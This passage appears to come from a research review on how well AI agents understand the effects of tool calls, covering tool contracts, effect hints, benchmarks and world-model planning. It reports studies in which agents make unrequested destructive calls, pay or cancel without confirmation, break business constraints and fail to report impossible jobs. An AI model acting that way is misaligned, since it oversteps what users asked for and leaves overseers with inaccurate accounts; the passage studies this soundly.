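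Execution traces, which record the state before and after a call, fixed this. Babu and Iyer tested whether software using each set of contracts could pick the right next tool at 283 steps. It did so at 84.1% of the steps with the contracts Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, and at 100% with contracts from traces. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the traces came mostly from successful runs of the benchmark's intended solutions, which the test also followed. Traces also can't show effects that never occurred during recording, and someone still has to design the fixed vocabulary of facts that the method needs.

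Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, obtained their statements by running the tools. They started from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark whose multi-turn part has 128 functions across eight simulated services, including a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. None of the functions' descriptions mentions that a call deletes, sends or pays for something. To find out what each function does, they:

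1. saved the complete simulated state, made a call, and saved the state again;
2. classed the function as a write if any successful call had changed the state, and otherwise as a read;
3. repeated each write, and classed it as idempotent if the second call never changed anything;
4. recorded the parts of the state that had changed as the footprint.

An analysis of 5,188 recorded runs and 2,041 successful extra test calls found 79 reads and 49 writes, 16 of which were not idempotent. Some results are hard to guess from a function's name. For example, the `cd` command, which changes the current folder, is idempotent when it moves into a named folder but not when it moves up a level, since each repetition moves up again.

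This procedure finds only the effects that the simulator includes. For example, contacting customer support changes nothing in the simulated state, and placing a stock order doesn't reduce the account balance. The procedure also can't determine whether a change is destructive, which Kovalenko and Redchych treat as a matter of judgement. They and two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each labelled the functions without seeing the others' labels.

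The two human and two model annotators agreed on nearly four in five of the write functions. The humans disagreed with the models on three functions. Only the models labelled overwriting a file as destructive, and only the humans gave that label to removing an empty folder. Only the models counted filing a support ticket, because it reaches the support staff. One human alone marked six more functions, including moving a file, unfollowing someone and pressing a car's brake pedal.

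Kovalenko and Redchych settled these cases by labeling a function destructive if any annotator had done so, which gave 24 destructive functions. Individual annotators had marked between 16 and 21. The choice of labels hardly affects how models rank, but it changes the counts a lot. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 70 unrequested destructive calls by one author's labels and 201 by the final ones. Counts of destructive calls from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same list of destructive functions.

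### Letting software use the contracts

One way to use a contract is to keep it away from the model altogether. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, proposed causal minimal tool filtering, in which the harness uses contracts to decide which tools the model sees. For the request "Move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM", it works like this:

1. The harness starts with the facts it has (`date`, `event_description`, `new_time`) and a goal (`event_updated`).
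2. It searches for the shortest sequence of tools that reaches the goal. A tool is usable if the facts it requires are available, and using it adds the facts it produces.
3. It finds `search_events` followed by `update_event`, and shows the model only `search_events`.
4. The model fills in the arguments, the call produces an `event_id`, and the harness searches again. This time it shows only `update_event`.

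Babu and Iyer compared this with other ways of choosing which of 100 tools to show, using four models and 102 tasks with calendars, email and files:

| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed | Wrong tool calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| The five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Every tool whose preconditions hold | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
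| Every tool on the shortest path | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on that path | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

Checking preconditions alone did worse than showing every tool. Combining preconditions with effects produced the large gain, since it lets the harness check whether a tool leads towards the goal. When Babu and Iyer repeated the test with the contracts from Contract2Tool and a slightly different set of models, the success rate was 98%, compared with 99% with the correct contracts and 77.5% when every tool was shown.

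However, a model that sees only one tool has almost nothing left to choose. These results show that the contracts and the search work, but they provide little evidence about whether models understand effects. The harness also received each task's goal in formal terms. A follow-up, *GIST-CMTF* (2026), points out that even accurate contracts are not enough without a goal state, and a real user's request doesn't come with one.

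The contracts are also simpler than those of STRIPS because they have no delete list. Once added, a fact never becomes false, so the method can't represent a falling balance or a cancelled booking. In the invoice example, `owes(customer, 1042)` would still hold after the charge, and the contract would allow a second charge. The tests couldn't show how much this matters because the tool replies were canned and no call could do any damage.

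The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of the tasks when it could see all the tools and 94% with filtering. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite completed every task either way, so filtering mainly saved tokens and prevented some mistakes along the way. Today's models are stronger than any of these, and on tasks this simple they would probably benefit in the same way as Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite.

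### Training a model on the effects

EffectWorld tests whether a model can learn good habits from tools with declared effects. The model sees each tool's name, description and parameters, and a prompt that gives the rules in words, such as confirming before any irreversible action. It doesn't normally see the declarations, which software uses to generate correct example runs and to check what the model does.

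Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 6,000 of these runs from the simulated office, mixed with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. Its success rate rose from 53% to 99% on new tasks of the kinds it had trained on, and from 52% to 81% on a harder set that included unfamiliar kinds of office task and irrelevant tools. Before this training, the model made 94 destructive calls without confirmation in 498 ordinary office tasks. Training removed nearly all such calls.

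The online shop tested transfer, because none of its tools appeared in training. Success still rose, from 74% to 83%, and the model used far fewer tokens. But it became less careful. Across 547 shop tasks, the untrained model made 7 purchases, cancellations or refunds without confirmation, while the trained versions made between 24 and 37. On the 28 tasks that involved buying something, success fell from 75% to between 21% and 39%, and the trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of them. They also often changed a delivery address without first reading the order.

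Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to associate confirming with the names of the office tools. To test this, they wrote each tool's effects into its description and gave the office tools different names in a third of the EffectWorld training runs. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance, and remained well above the untrained model's 7. Another version, trained to decline when no tool fits the request, made 64 such calls. A version trained by preference learning, which contrasts good and bad next steps, made 5, but it completed 67% of the shop tasks, compared with 84% for a control with the same amount of further training.

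Three other small models showed the same pattern, making 1, 2 and 2 unconfirmed calls in the shop before training and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. Their low starting counts are weaker evidence of caution, because these models completed less than 15% of the shop tasks and so had fewer chances to make an unconfirmed call. The untrained Qwen3-4B is a fairer comparison because it completed three quarters of the tasks. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters, and larger ones might generalise better.

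### Showing the effects to the model

CAREFUL-Bench tests the simplest use of effect statements, which is showing them to the model. Its scoring is also stricter than that of BFCL, which compares the final state of the services with that of a reference solution and so can give full marks to a model that deletes a file and then recreates it. CAREFUL-Bench replays every call and counts the destructive ones that the reference solution doesn't include. A conversation passes the stricter test only if it has no such calls and no repeated non-idempotent writes.

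On the 200 basic conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B, an open model specialised in tool use, made 48 unrequested destructive calls. It scored 77.0% by BFCL's standard and 62.5% by the stricter one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 17 such calls, and its score fell only from 71.5% to 69.0%, which put it ahead of Llama-xLAM-2-8B by the stricter standard. These calls were especially common when the benchmark withheld a function that the task needed, because models tended to substitute a destructive function for the missing one. Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 104 of them in 200 conversations of this kind. A model that made such a substitution had not accounted for the difference between the call's effect and what the user wanted.

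Kovalenko and Redchych then added the effect declarations to the function descriptions, worded as MCP's read-only, destructive and idempotent hints. They changed nothing else and didn't instruct the models to use the hints. They ran seven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 800 conversations each, with and without the hints.

The hints had no statistically significant effect on any of the eight models, and average accuracy changed by at most 1.9 points. Unrequested destructive calls, which the hints should have reduced, fell slightly for three models and rose for five. The count went from 201 to 193 for Claude Haiku 5.5, from 256 to 301 for Qwen3-8B, and from 366 to 464 for Falcon3-7B. The significance tests compared completed conversations, not these counts. They therefore don't establish that the hints made anything worse, but there is also no sign that the hints made the models more careful.

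One objection is that the standard benchmark penalizes caution. Its users follow a fixed script and never answer questions, so a model that stops to ask for permission fails that turn. Kovalenko and Redchych therefore ran a separate test, without the hints, in which a scripted user could answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points, mostly in conversations where it had asked for clarification. Models still rarely asked for permission. Only 3.8% of Haiku's destructive calls followed a confirmation, as did 1.4% or less of each other model's. The task required a destructive call in 712 of the 800 conversations. Haiku completed 6 of these with every destructive call confirmed, Llama-xLAM-2-8B completed one, and no other model completed any.

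BFCL's users generally ask for the action outright and supply all the details, and nobody had told the models to confirm, so these figures don't show that 96% of Haiku's destructive calls were mistakes. Many people who ask an agent to delete a particular file would be annoyed if it asked whether they were sure. The unrequested calls are better evidence of a problem because the user had not asked for the action.

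### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between these studies is who acts on the statement. In causal filtering, the harness reads the contract and removes the other tools, whereas in CAREFUL-Bench the model receives a label that it can ignore. The statements also differ in content. A contract that links `search_events` to `update_event` through an `event_id` helps with choosing the next step, but the label `destructive: true` does not.

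The labels may also have given the models little new information. A model can infer that `delete_message` deletes something and that `book_flight` costs money. If so, the models lacked a reason to act on this information. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports a similar gap. A simple classifier on a model's internal activations could detect whether a task needed a tool, even when the model then failed to act accordingly. This is only an analogy, because the study concerns the need for a tool and not the tool's effects.

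EffectWorld gives this explanation some support. The untrained Qwen3-4B saw no effect labels, but it was prompted to confirm irreversible actions, and it made only 7 unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop. In CAREFUL-Bench, the models had labels in one test and a user who could answer in another, but they were never given a rule about confirming, and they almost never asked for permission. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, and the same prompt didn't prevent 94 unconfirmed calls in the office. Still, it suggests that an instruction may matter more than a label. Kovalenko and Redchych have not tested the hints together with an instruction to follow them. That test would be most informative with tools like `mark_invoice_paid`, whose name gives no clue that it emails the customer.

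Kovalenko and Redchych had $100 to spend on commercial models, so they tested the hints on open models of up to 8 billion parameters and on Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of Anthropic's current models that they considered. Larger models may make better use of the same hints.

A harness that enforces contracts also enforces the mistakes in them. When Babu and Iyer's contracts came from documentation alone, the filter left the model with no tool at 7.8% of steps. If the contracts are only shown to the model, a mistake does no harm when the model ignores it. Checking contracts against real runs is therefore more important when software enforces them.

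## How well do models predict what a call will change?

Before marking an invoice as paid, an agent might predict that the customer will get an email. Researchers can test this ability by giving a model a planned call and comparing the changes it predicts with the changes that follow. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *World of Workflows*, using business software in which many effects never appear in the tool's reply.

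### A company system with hidden workflows

The software is a developer copy of ServiceNow, which companies use to manage IT support, equipment and staff requests. It has more than 4,000 business rules, which make immediate changes to records, and 55 active workflows, which can run through many steps and several tables. Agents act on it through 108 MCP tools. In one example, updating an incident (a reported IT problem) led to 88 recorded changes across four tables.

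Gupta and colleagues gave agents one of two kinds of feedback. The first was just the tool's reply, such as a success message or an error. The second added a log of the database changes that followed the call, listing the table, column, old value and new value for each. The log included changes made by workflows and left out only some internal system tables. It did not include the rules the workflows follow.

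The main example concerns company assets with clearance levels. The agent must not give anyone an asset that requires more clearance than they have. Two workflows run in the background. One lowers a user's clearance by a level when they are assigned an asset and now have more than three assets. The other takes away assets a user no longer qualifies for whenever their clearance changes.

Suppose a user with three assets has clearance level 3, and the agent must assign them assets D and E, which both require level 3:

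1. The agent assigns D. The user qualifies, and the reply reports success.
2. The user now has four assets, so the first workflow lowers their clearance to level 2.
3. The lower clearance triggers the second workflow, which takes D away again, along with any other asset that requires level 3.
4. The agent assigns E, still assuming that the user has level 3. This breaks the rule, but the reply reports success again.

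As with the second receipt in the invoice example, the call had an effect the agent didn't expect, but here that effect also made the next call inappropriate.

### How often agents succeed without breaking a rule

The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, an agent carries out a job of about 13 calls while respecting stated constraints. In another 50, a model reads the record of a finished run and identifies which constraint was broken and which call broke it. The other 134 are prediction tasks, half forward (predicting changes from calls) and half inverse (inferring calls from changes).

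Task success is the share of the agent's jobs in which the final database meets the goal. Constrained success is the share in which the agent also breaks no constraint along the way.

| Model | Task success, replies only | Task success, with log | Constrained success, replies only | Constrained success, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 32% | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 42% | 6% | 16% |
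| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 58% | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 8% | 14% |

When agents saw only the replies, they broke a constraint in most of the jobs they completed. With the log, Sonnet 4.5 completed 15 of the 50 jobs without breaking a constraint, up from 2, while the other models gained between 3 and 6 jobs. The 50 jobs are five variations on each of ten templates, so they are weaker evidence than 50 unrelated jobs. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

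Few agents in real companies would have this log. Gupta and colleagues point out that such logs are costly and slow to obtain, and often require special access rights.

### Is the problem seeing or reasoning?

Even with the log, Sonnet 4.5 failed 70% of the jobs by the stricter measure. It missed the goal in 42% and reached it while breaking a constraint in another 28%. Poor reasoning might explain all of these failures, since the agent could see what had changed. Gupta and colleagues lean toward this explanation, describing the models as "greedy planners" that make the next call succeed and ignore its later consequences.

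However, the log arrives only after the call, so an agent can't use it to predict that a fourth asset will lower the user's clearance. By the time the agent reads about the change, a constraint may already be broken. Some of the failures therefore come from not knowing the rules, which the log doesn't show. That is less of an excuse for other failures, such as agents generally not trying to reverse a violation. No model recognised that some jobs were impossible under the constraints, although the prompt specifically asked agents to report such cases.

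The tasks with finished runs separate seeing from reasoning better, because the model doesn't have to predict anything. With only the replies, the four models tested found the broken constraint and the responsible call in 4 to 6% of runs. With the log, they did so in 24 to 42%. On runs with a single violation, models scored 70 to 80% with the log and 10 to 20% without it. (All these single-violation scores are multiples of ten, so the set was probably small.)

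Models from 2025 could usually trace one violation when given the evidence, but they often failed when several violations interacted. Gupta and colleagues suspect that length contributed to these failures, since runs with several violations averaged 109,000 tokens, about twice as many as runs with one.

### Forward and inverse prediction

In the forward tasks, the model receives a sequence of calls and predicts every change in the log. The score is the overlap between the predicted and actual changes:

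overlap = |predicted ∩ actual| / |predicted ∪ actual|

A prediction counts only if the table, column, old value and new value are all correct. If a model predicts four changes, three of them correctly, and ten changes happen, the overlap score is 3/11, or 27%. Missed changes and wrong predictions both lower the score.

Over sequences of one to five calls, the average overlap was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly predicted too few changes. For example, models overlooked that creating an incident also updates a table of metrics. All three models did fairly well on managing users (more than 50% overlap) and poorly on knowledge articles and catalogue items.

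In the inverse tasks, the model sees the changes and has to infer the calls. The three models named the right tool 78 to 82% of the time, but they got the tool and all its parameters right only 18 to 28% of the time. A common mistake was to give a username where the tool needs an internal identifier, so the low scores reflect confusion about identifiers as well as about effects. Naming the tool is easier than forward prediction, because a change in the incident table is a strong clue that the call concerned an incident.

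The forward test shows how well models can guess the effects of calls in a company whose rules they haven't seen, and in 2025 they guessed badly. The prompt included the table definitions, the tools and some examples, but not the workflows, so even a perfect reasoner could not have deduced that a fourth asset lowers someone's clearance. Gupta and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the results prove that language models "are not simulating the world".

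### What changes when the model can read the rules

Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, tested what happens when the model does get the rules. Most of them work at ServiceNow. They treat a company's configuration c, meaning its business rules, workflows and policies, as a separate input to the transition:

s′ = T(s, a, c)

The same call can thus have different effects at two companies that use the same software.

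The CascadeBench benchmark uses invented tables, so models can't rely on memory. In each example, one call sets off between three and seven rules on a live ServiceNow system, which records what actually changes. Models predict the changes under three conditions: with no rules, with the option to look up the rules in the live system first, or with all the relevant rules in the prompt.

| Model | Overlap without rules | Overlap when it can look up rules | Overlap with rules in the prompt |
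|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 32% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 31% | 41% |

Supplying the rules roughly quadrupled the overlap, so most of what the models could predict depended on information they normally lack. But the overlap was still only about 40% when everything relevant was in the prompt. Part of the shortfall came from predicting the wrong exact values. With the rules supplied, overlap rose to between 58 and 62% when a prediction only had to identify the right field in the right table. Models also tended to miss rules that create a new record, and each such rule adds 7 to 12 changes to the log.

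A breakdown of 37 runs shows which effects models need the rules to predict. Some effects follow from the table definitions alone, such as a new user being active by default. Without the rules, the four models in the table scored 56 to 58% on these effects and 0 to 4% on cascades, in which one rule's change reaches other tables. When they could look up the rules, they scored 62 to 65% on cascades, close to their scores with the rules in the prompt. These scores don't depend on predicting the exact values. The models did worse where two rules write different values to the same field, because the outcome depends on an order of execution that the configuration doesn't show.

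An agent with permission to read the accounting system's settings could discover an effect like the automatic receipt in the invoice example. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that many companies restrict such access, in which case the agent still has to guess.

Nair and colleagues also ran newer models on the forward tasks from World of Workflows. For a single call, Opus 4.6 had an overlap of 40% without looking anything up and 45% when it could query the system. By the fifth call in a sequence, these figures had fallen to about 10% and 20%. Sonnet 4.6 scored lower on single calls (32%) than the older Sonnet 4.5 (36%). They did not rerun the agent's jobs, so their results don't show whether constrained success has improved.

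Training a model on past changes is an alternative to looking up the rules, but the gains transferred poorly. After training on recorded changes from simulated companies, the open model Gemma 4 31B reached 92% overlap on test cases like those in its training data. On CascadeBench it scored 41%, 3 points more than before training, even though it had the rules in both tests.

### Predicting when nothing is hidden

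*MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has no hidden rules. It is based on MongoDB, a database that stores its records as documents and has public rules for matching a query to them. In each of the 300 items, a model sees about eight documents and a filter, and has to say which documents the filter matches. The filters only read data, but an agent could use the same filter in a command that deletes every match.

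Every item combines three or four known pitfalls. For example, suppose a field is 5 in one document, null (an explicit empty value) in another and missing from a third. In MongoDB, a filter for values "greater than null" matches none of them, although it looks as if it should match the first.

| Model | All matches right | All matches right, with a summary of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 91% |
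| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 93% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 95% |

The summary, with about one line for each of ten pitfalls, brought the three weaker models up to GPT-5.5's level. This suggests that they mostly didn't know the rules, even though the rules are public. Between 5 and 9% of answers were still wrong with the summary, so the models also sometimes misapplied rules they had just read. These error rates are probably higher than for everyday queries because the items focus on pitfalls.

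GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the items, 100 each. They got 10%, 11% and 31% of their own items wrong, so a model that can write a valid query doesn't always know what it will match. Most of GPT-5.5's wrong answers included documents that don't match, which would make a deletion look larger than it is. Most of Opus 4.8's left out documents that do match, so an agent relying on them would delete more than it expected to.

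### Language models as simulators of tools

A model can predict the text a call returns instead of listing changes in a database. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Word to World*, using five text environments. They compared seven prompted models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with small open models that they trained on recorded interactions. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

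| Environment | Best prompted model, given three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 73% | 99% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49% | 71% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66% | 79% |
| StableToolBench (calls to many services) | 0% | 49% |

Predictions were most accurate in small environments with fixed rules, where opening a drawer always works the same way. They were least accurate in StableToolBench, the environment most like an agent's ordinary tools. An exact match is hard to achieve there because a reply may contain data the model cannot know. But even on a more lenient score for shared words, prompted models reached at most 14%, compared with 79% for the trained model. Accuracy on StableToolBench was still rising after 160,000 training examples, whereas in the three simplest environments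 it levelled off at around 20,000.

Li and colleagues then let agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulator and replayed their actions in the real environment. In the three simplest environments, the replayed runs succeeded 91 to 96% as often as runs in the real environment. In WebShop this ratio was 67%, mainly because the simulator couldn't reproduce the shop's varied search results. When the researchers started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 56% to nearly 100%. They didn't test chains of calls in StableToolBench, where each example is a single call.

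*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes two larger simulation models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions from seven kinds of environment, including MCP tools and command lines. They outperformed leading general-purpose models on the team's own benchmark, which scores predicted replies against real ones. The team uses them mainly to train agents, including for tasks where practising on the real system would have irreversible effects.

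A simulator can predict a tool's replies well and still miss its effects. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change the state without producing any informative output. Similarly, a simulator of the accounting system could correctly predict that `mark_invoice_paid` returns "ok" without representing the receipt at all. This mistake would show up only if the agent later looked in the mailbox.

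### Must a capable agent have a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that may seem to conflict with these poor results. It says that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The assumptions are:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
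- The agent sees the complete state, and its choices are not random.
- For every goal with up to n successive subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A δ of 0 means that the agent is perfect, and a δ of 1 means that nothing is guaranteed.

Let P be the true probability that an action a in state s leads to state s′. The theorem says that someone who knows only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can compute an estimate P̂ with

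|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses an agent's choices to work out how likely a call's outcomes are. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a call fails. The agent can press button A and then try to see at most k failures in 100 calls, or press button B and try to see more than k. A competent agent picks the likelier outcome. The experimenter repeats the question for different values of k. If the agent switches from B to A at around k = 10, the failure rate must be about 10%.

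With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate for a call that works 90% of the time is off by at most 4.5 percentage points. For an effect that occurs 1% of the time, the maximum error is 1.5 points, which is larger than the probability itself. So even a very capable agent's predictions may carry no information about a rare side effect.

The theorem doesn't show that today's agents understand any given application, because it infers knowledge from competence in that same environment. Sonnet 4.5's constrained success of 4% on jobs of about 13 calls would correspond very roughly to δ = 0.96 and n = 13. For an event with a 50% chance, the formula then allows an error of 1.02. Since probabilities lie between 0 and 1, that is no constraint at all. (The comparison is generous to the agent, since the theorem needs a guarantee for every goal and 4% is an average.)

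Business applications also violate the assumptions. An agent that has emailed a customer cannot return to a state in which the email was never sent, so some states are unreachable from others. Administrators change rules, which changes the transition probabilities. And the agent sees only a small part of the state.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement that the agent see everything, and also allows random choices, provided δ is below ½. But the goals must still concern the real state. Cifuentes notes that if they concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An agent trained to obtain replies that look successful could therefore do well without ever learning about the second receipt.

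Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any transition probabilities. They stress that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their experiment suggests that the theorem's assumptions may not need to hold strictly. They recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, though they used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which is far smaller than a ServiceNow database.

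### Looking inside the model

A model might represent an effect internally and still leave it out of its prediction. Researchers can look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, but no published studies seem to probe for what a tool call will change.

Existing studies mostly concern the model's own decisions. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes earlier probing work on tools as mainly about whether to make a call and whether a call has gone wrong, and itself examines which capabilities a request needs. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that influences whether the model calls a tool. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a probe on the open model GPT-OSS-20B predicted the agent's next action with 66% accuracy,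 compared with 25% by chance. This is evidence about the agent's plans, but it doesn't show whether the model also represents their results.

The closest work to a probe for a tool call's effects is *PRISM* (2026), which uses activations from just before a model starts its answer to predict whether it will make an unsafe tool call. But such a probe could work by detecting a suspicious request, without using any information about what the call would do.

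A direct test looks feasible because Kovalenko and Redchych's work on CAREFUL-Bench already produced a record of what thousands of calls changed. Someone could train a probe to predict those changes from a model's activations just before each call, then test it on tools left out of its training, so that it couldn't rely on memorising what each tool does. If the probe worked, it would suggest that models that ignored the effect hints already had much of the information the hints contained.

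## Does predicting or checking before a call make agents more reliable?

Before an agent charges a customer's card, it can predict the result using a world model in place of the payment service, or it can read the real records to check, for instance, whether the customer has already paid. Prediction can cover any call without accessing the real system, but its accuracy depends on the world model. Reading the records gives the agent facts, though only about what the application stores now.

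### Choosing a call by its predicted result

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes the usual procedure for using predictions as propose, simulate and score. The agent proposes a few candidate calls, the world model predicts the state that each would lead to, and the agent makes the call with the best predicted result. Write P̂(s′ | s, a) for the world model's estimate of how likely each next state is, and V(s′) for how good that state would be. The agent then chooses the call with the highest expected value:

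a* = argmaxₐ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose settling invoice 1042 is worth 10 and charging the customer twice is worth −300. If the world model gives a 5% chance that the customer has already paid, charging the card now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so the agent should do something else first. An agent that considered only the most likely result would charge the card.

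To look further ahead, a planner feeds each predicted state back into the world model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that this carries small mistakes forward into later predictions. In the simplest case, where each prediction is right with probability p and the model never recovers from a mistake, a prediction k calls ahead is right with probability pᵏ. At 95% per call, that is 77% after five calls and 36% after twenty. For business software, accuracy is well below 95% even one call ahead.

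An agent that searches over plans can also choose one that looks good only because a prediction is wrong. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that charging the card also marks the invoice as paid. A plan that skips `mark_invoice_paid` then seems to work, and the agent prefers it because it is one step shorter than the correct plan.

Better one-step predictions don't always fix this. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a small visual world model. On nearby goals, success rates rose with prediction accuracy, from 78% to 84% to 94%. On more distant goals, the rates were 54%, 12% and 20%, and the two most accurate versions did worse than random actions. This was one model on one task, but *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports a similar decline for WebDreamer, a system that prompts a language model to imagine the result of each action on a website.

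### DyMo: predicting whether a call will pass

DyMo, short for dynamics modelling, trains a single model both to write calls and to predict their results. Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, developed it with a small model from the company Cohere. Training has two stages:

1. The model learns from two sets of examples. One pairs requests with correct calls. The other contains requests, calls and the results of those calls, taken from logs of earlier runs, including failed ones.
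2. The model then practises by reinforcement learning. It writes two calls for each request, and the test environment runs both. Training makes successful calls more likely and also teaches the model to predict the result that each call received.

When the trained model is in use, it chooses calls by a method called self-verification sampling:

1. The model writes several candidate calls without running any of them.
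2. For each candidate, it estimates the probability that the result will be a pass.
3. The agent runs only the candidate with the highest probability.
4. In a version that can decline, the agent runs this candidate only if its probability is above 0.92. Otherwise it tells the user that it can't carry out the request reliably.

Guo and colleagues tested this on single requests from an earlier version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The "state" the model predicted was the message from the benchmark's checker, which reports either a pass or an error. After the first training stage, the model predicted this result correctly 93.6% of the time, although only about 73% of its own calls passed. Because the model was better at judging calls than at writing them, sampling several and choosing among them can help.

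On held-out requests, the model scored 86.7% after both stages, compared with 80.2% for a version that had the same reinforcement learning but no training in prediction. Choosing among 64 candidates raised the score only a little further, to 88.4%. The benefit was larger when the model had to succeed on the same request several times in a row:

| Attempts that must all succeed | Without self-verification | With self-verification | Candidates per attempt |
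|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 89% | 64 |
| 2 | 82% | 88% | 32 |
| 8 | 76% | 86% | 8 |
| 32 | 67% | 78% | 2 |

With 64 candidates and the option to decline, the model turned down 13% of requests and got about 94.5% of the rest right. By these figures, it made a wrong call on about 5% of all requests, compared with about 12% when it always had to answer. It also answered fewer requests correctly, about 82% of the total instead of 88%. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it rejected many correct calls. Avoiding more wrong calls is worth that loss for payments, but probably not for weather lookups.

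DyMo's checker compares each call with a known correct answer, so the model learns to predict whether a call suits the request, not which records it will change. A real payment service would accept a well-formed charge to the wrong customer, which the checker would mark as an error. The same training could in principle use logs of real state changes, but Guo and colleagues didn't test this. They also left multi-turn tasks to later work.

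### Previewing office software

*Computer-Using World Model* describes a simulator that predicts how Word, Excel and PowerPoint will respond when an agent clicks or types. Given the current screenshot and a proposed action, one model first describes in words what will change, for example that column H becomes selected. An image-editing model then redraws the screenshot to match. Both models were trained on recordings of other agents using Office, with descriptions of the changes written by GPT-5.

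The agent proposes several actions, looks at the predicted screen for each, and carries out one. In one example, an agent has to password-protect a workbook, and the previews show that, of the candidate actions, only "Protect Workbook" leads towards the goal.

| Agent | Score without previews | With predicted screenshots | With screenshots and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
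| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2% | 40.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% | 41.4% |

Screenshots raised all four agents' scores, but only by 0.6 to 2.9 points. The paper's headline gains of 4% and 8% are relative to the starting scores. With the descriptions added, every agent scored lower than with screenshots alone, and two scored lower than with no preview. One explanation the paper suggests is that the text and the picture sometimes contradicted each other.

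### Rehearsing a whole plan with MCP tools

Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, tested agents that look further ahead by drafting a complete plan while a world model simulates the reply to each call. The agents then run the chosen plan on real MCP servers. The comparison agent has no world model and chooses each call after reading the real replies so far. The test used 24 tasks that each needed two or three servers, and a language model was one of the graders.

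The overall score combines completing the task, choosing suitable tools and planning well. There were six set-ups with a world model for each planner, so the table gives ranges:

| Planner | Overall, no world model | Overall, with one | Requirements met, no world model | Requirements met, with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.1 | 30.1–44.8 | 46.8 | 31.4–38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.6 | 36.0–52.1 | 66.6 | 41.6–51.0 |

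Rehearsal usually raised the weaker planner's overall score, mostly by improving the choice of tools and parameters. It lowered the stronger planner's score in every setup. With both planners, the agents met fewer of the users' requirements with rehearsal than without it.

An invented reply can't contain the real identifier or search result that the next call depends on. The rehearsing agents also couldn't revise their plans once real replies came in, because Ganapavarapu and Patel left that step out to save money. The results therefore reflect the disadvantage of committing to a plan early as well as the quality of the predictions.

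Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the standard score undervalues rehearsal. Every real call by the rehearsing agents succeeded, while Sonnet 4.6 on its own made nearly 30 calls per task, and 84% of them succeeded. When they added a measure that rewards few calls and few failures, five of the six rehearsing set-ups scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 on its own. But an agent can also score well on this measure by doing very little. The set-up with a perfect score averaged 1.1 calls per task, although the tasks needed at least two servers.

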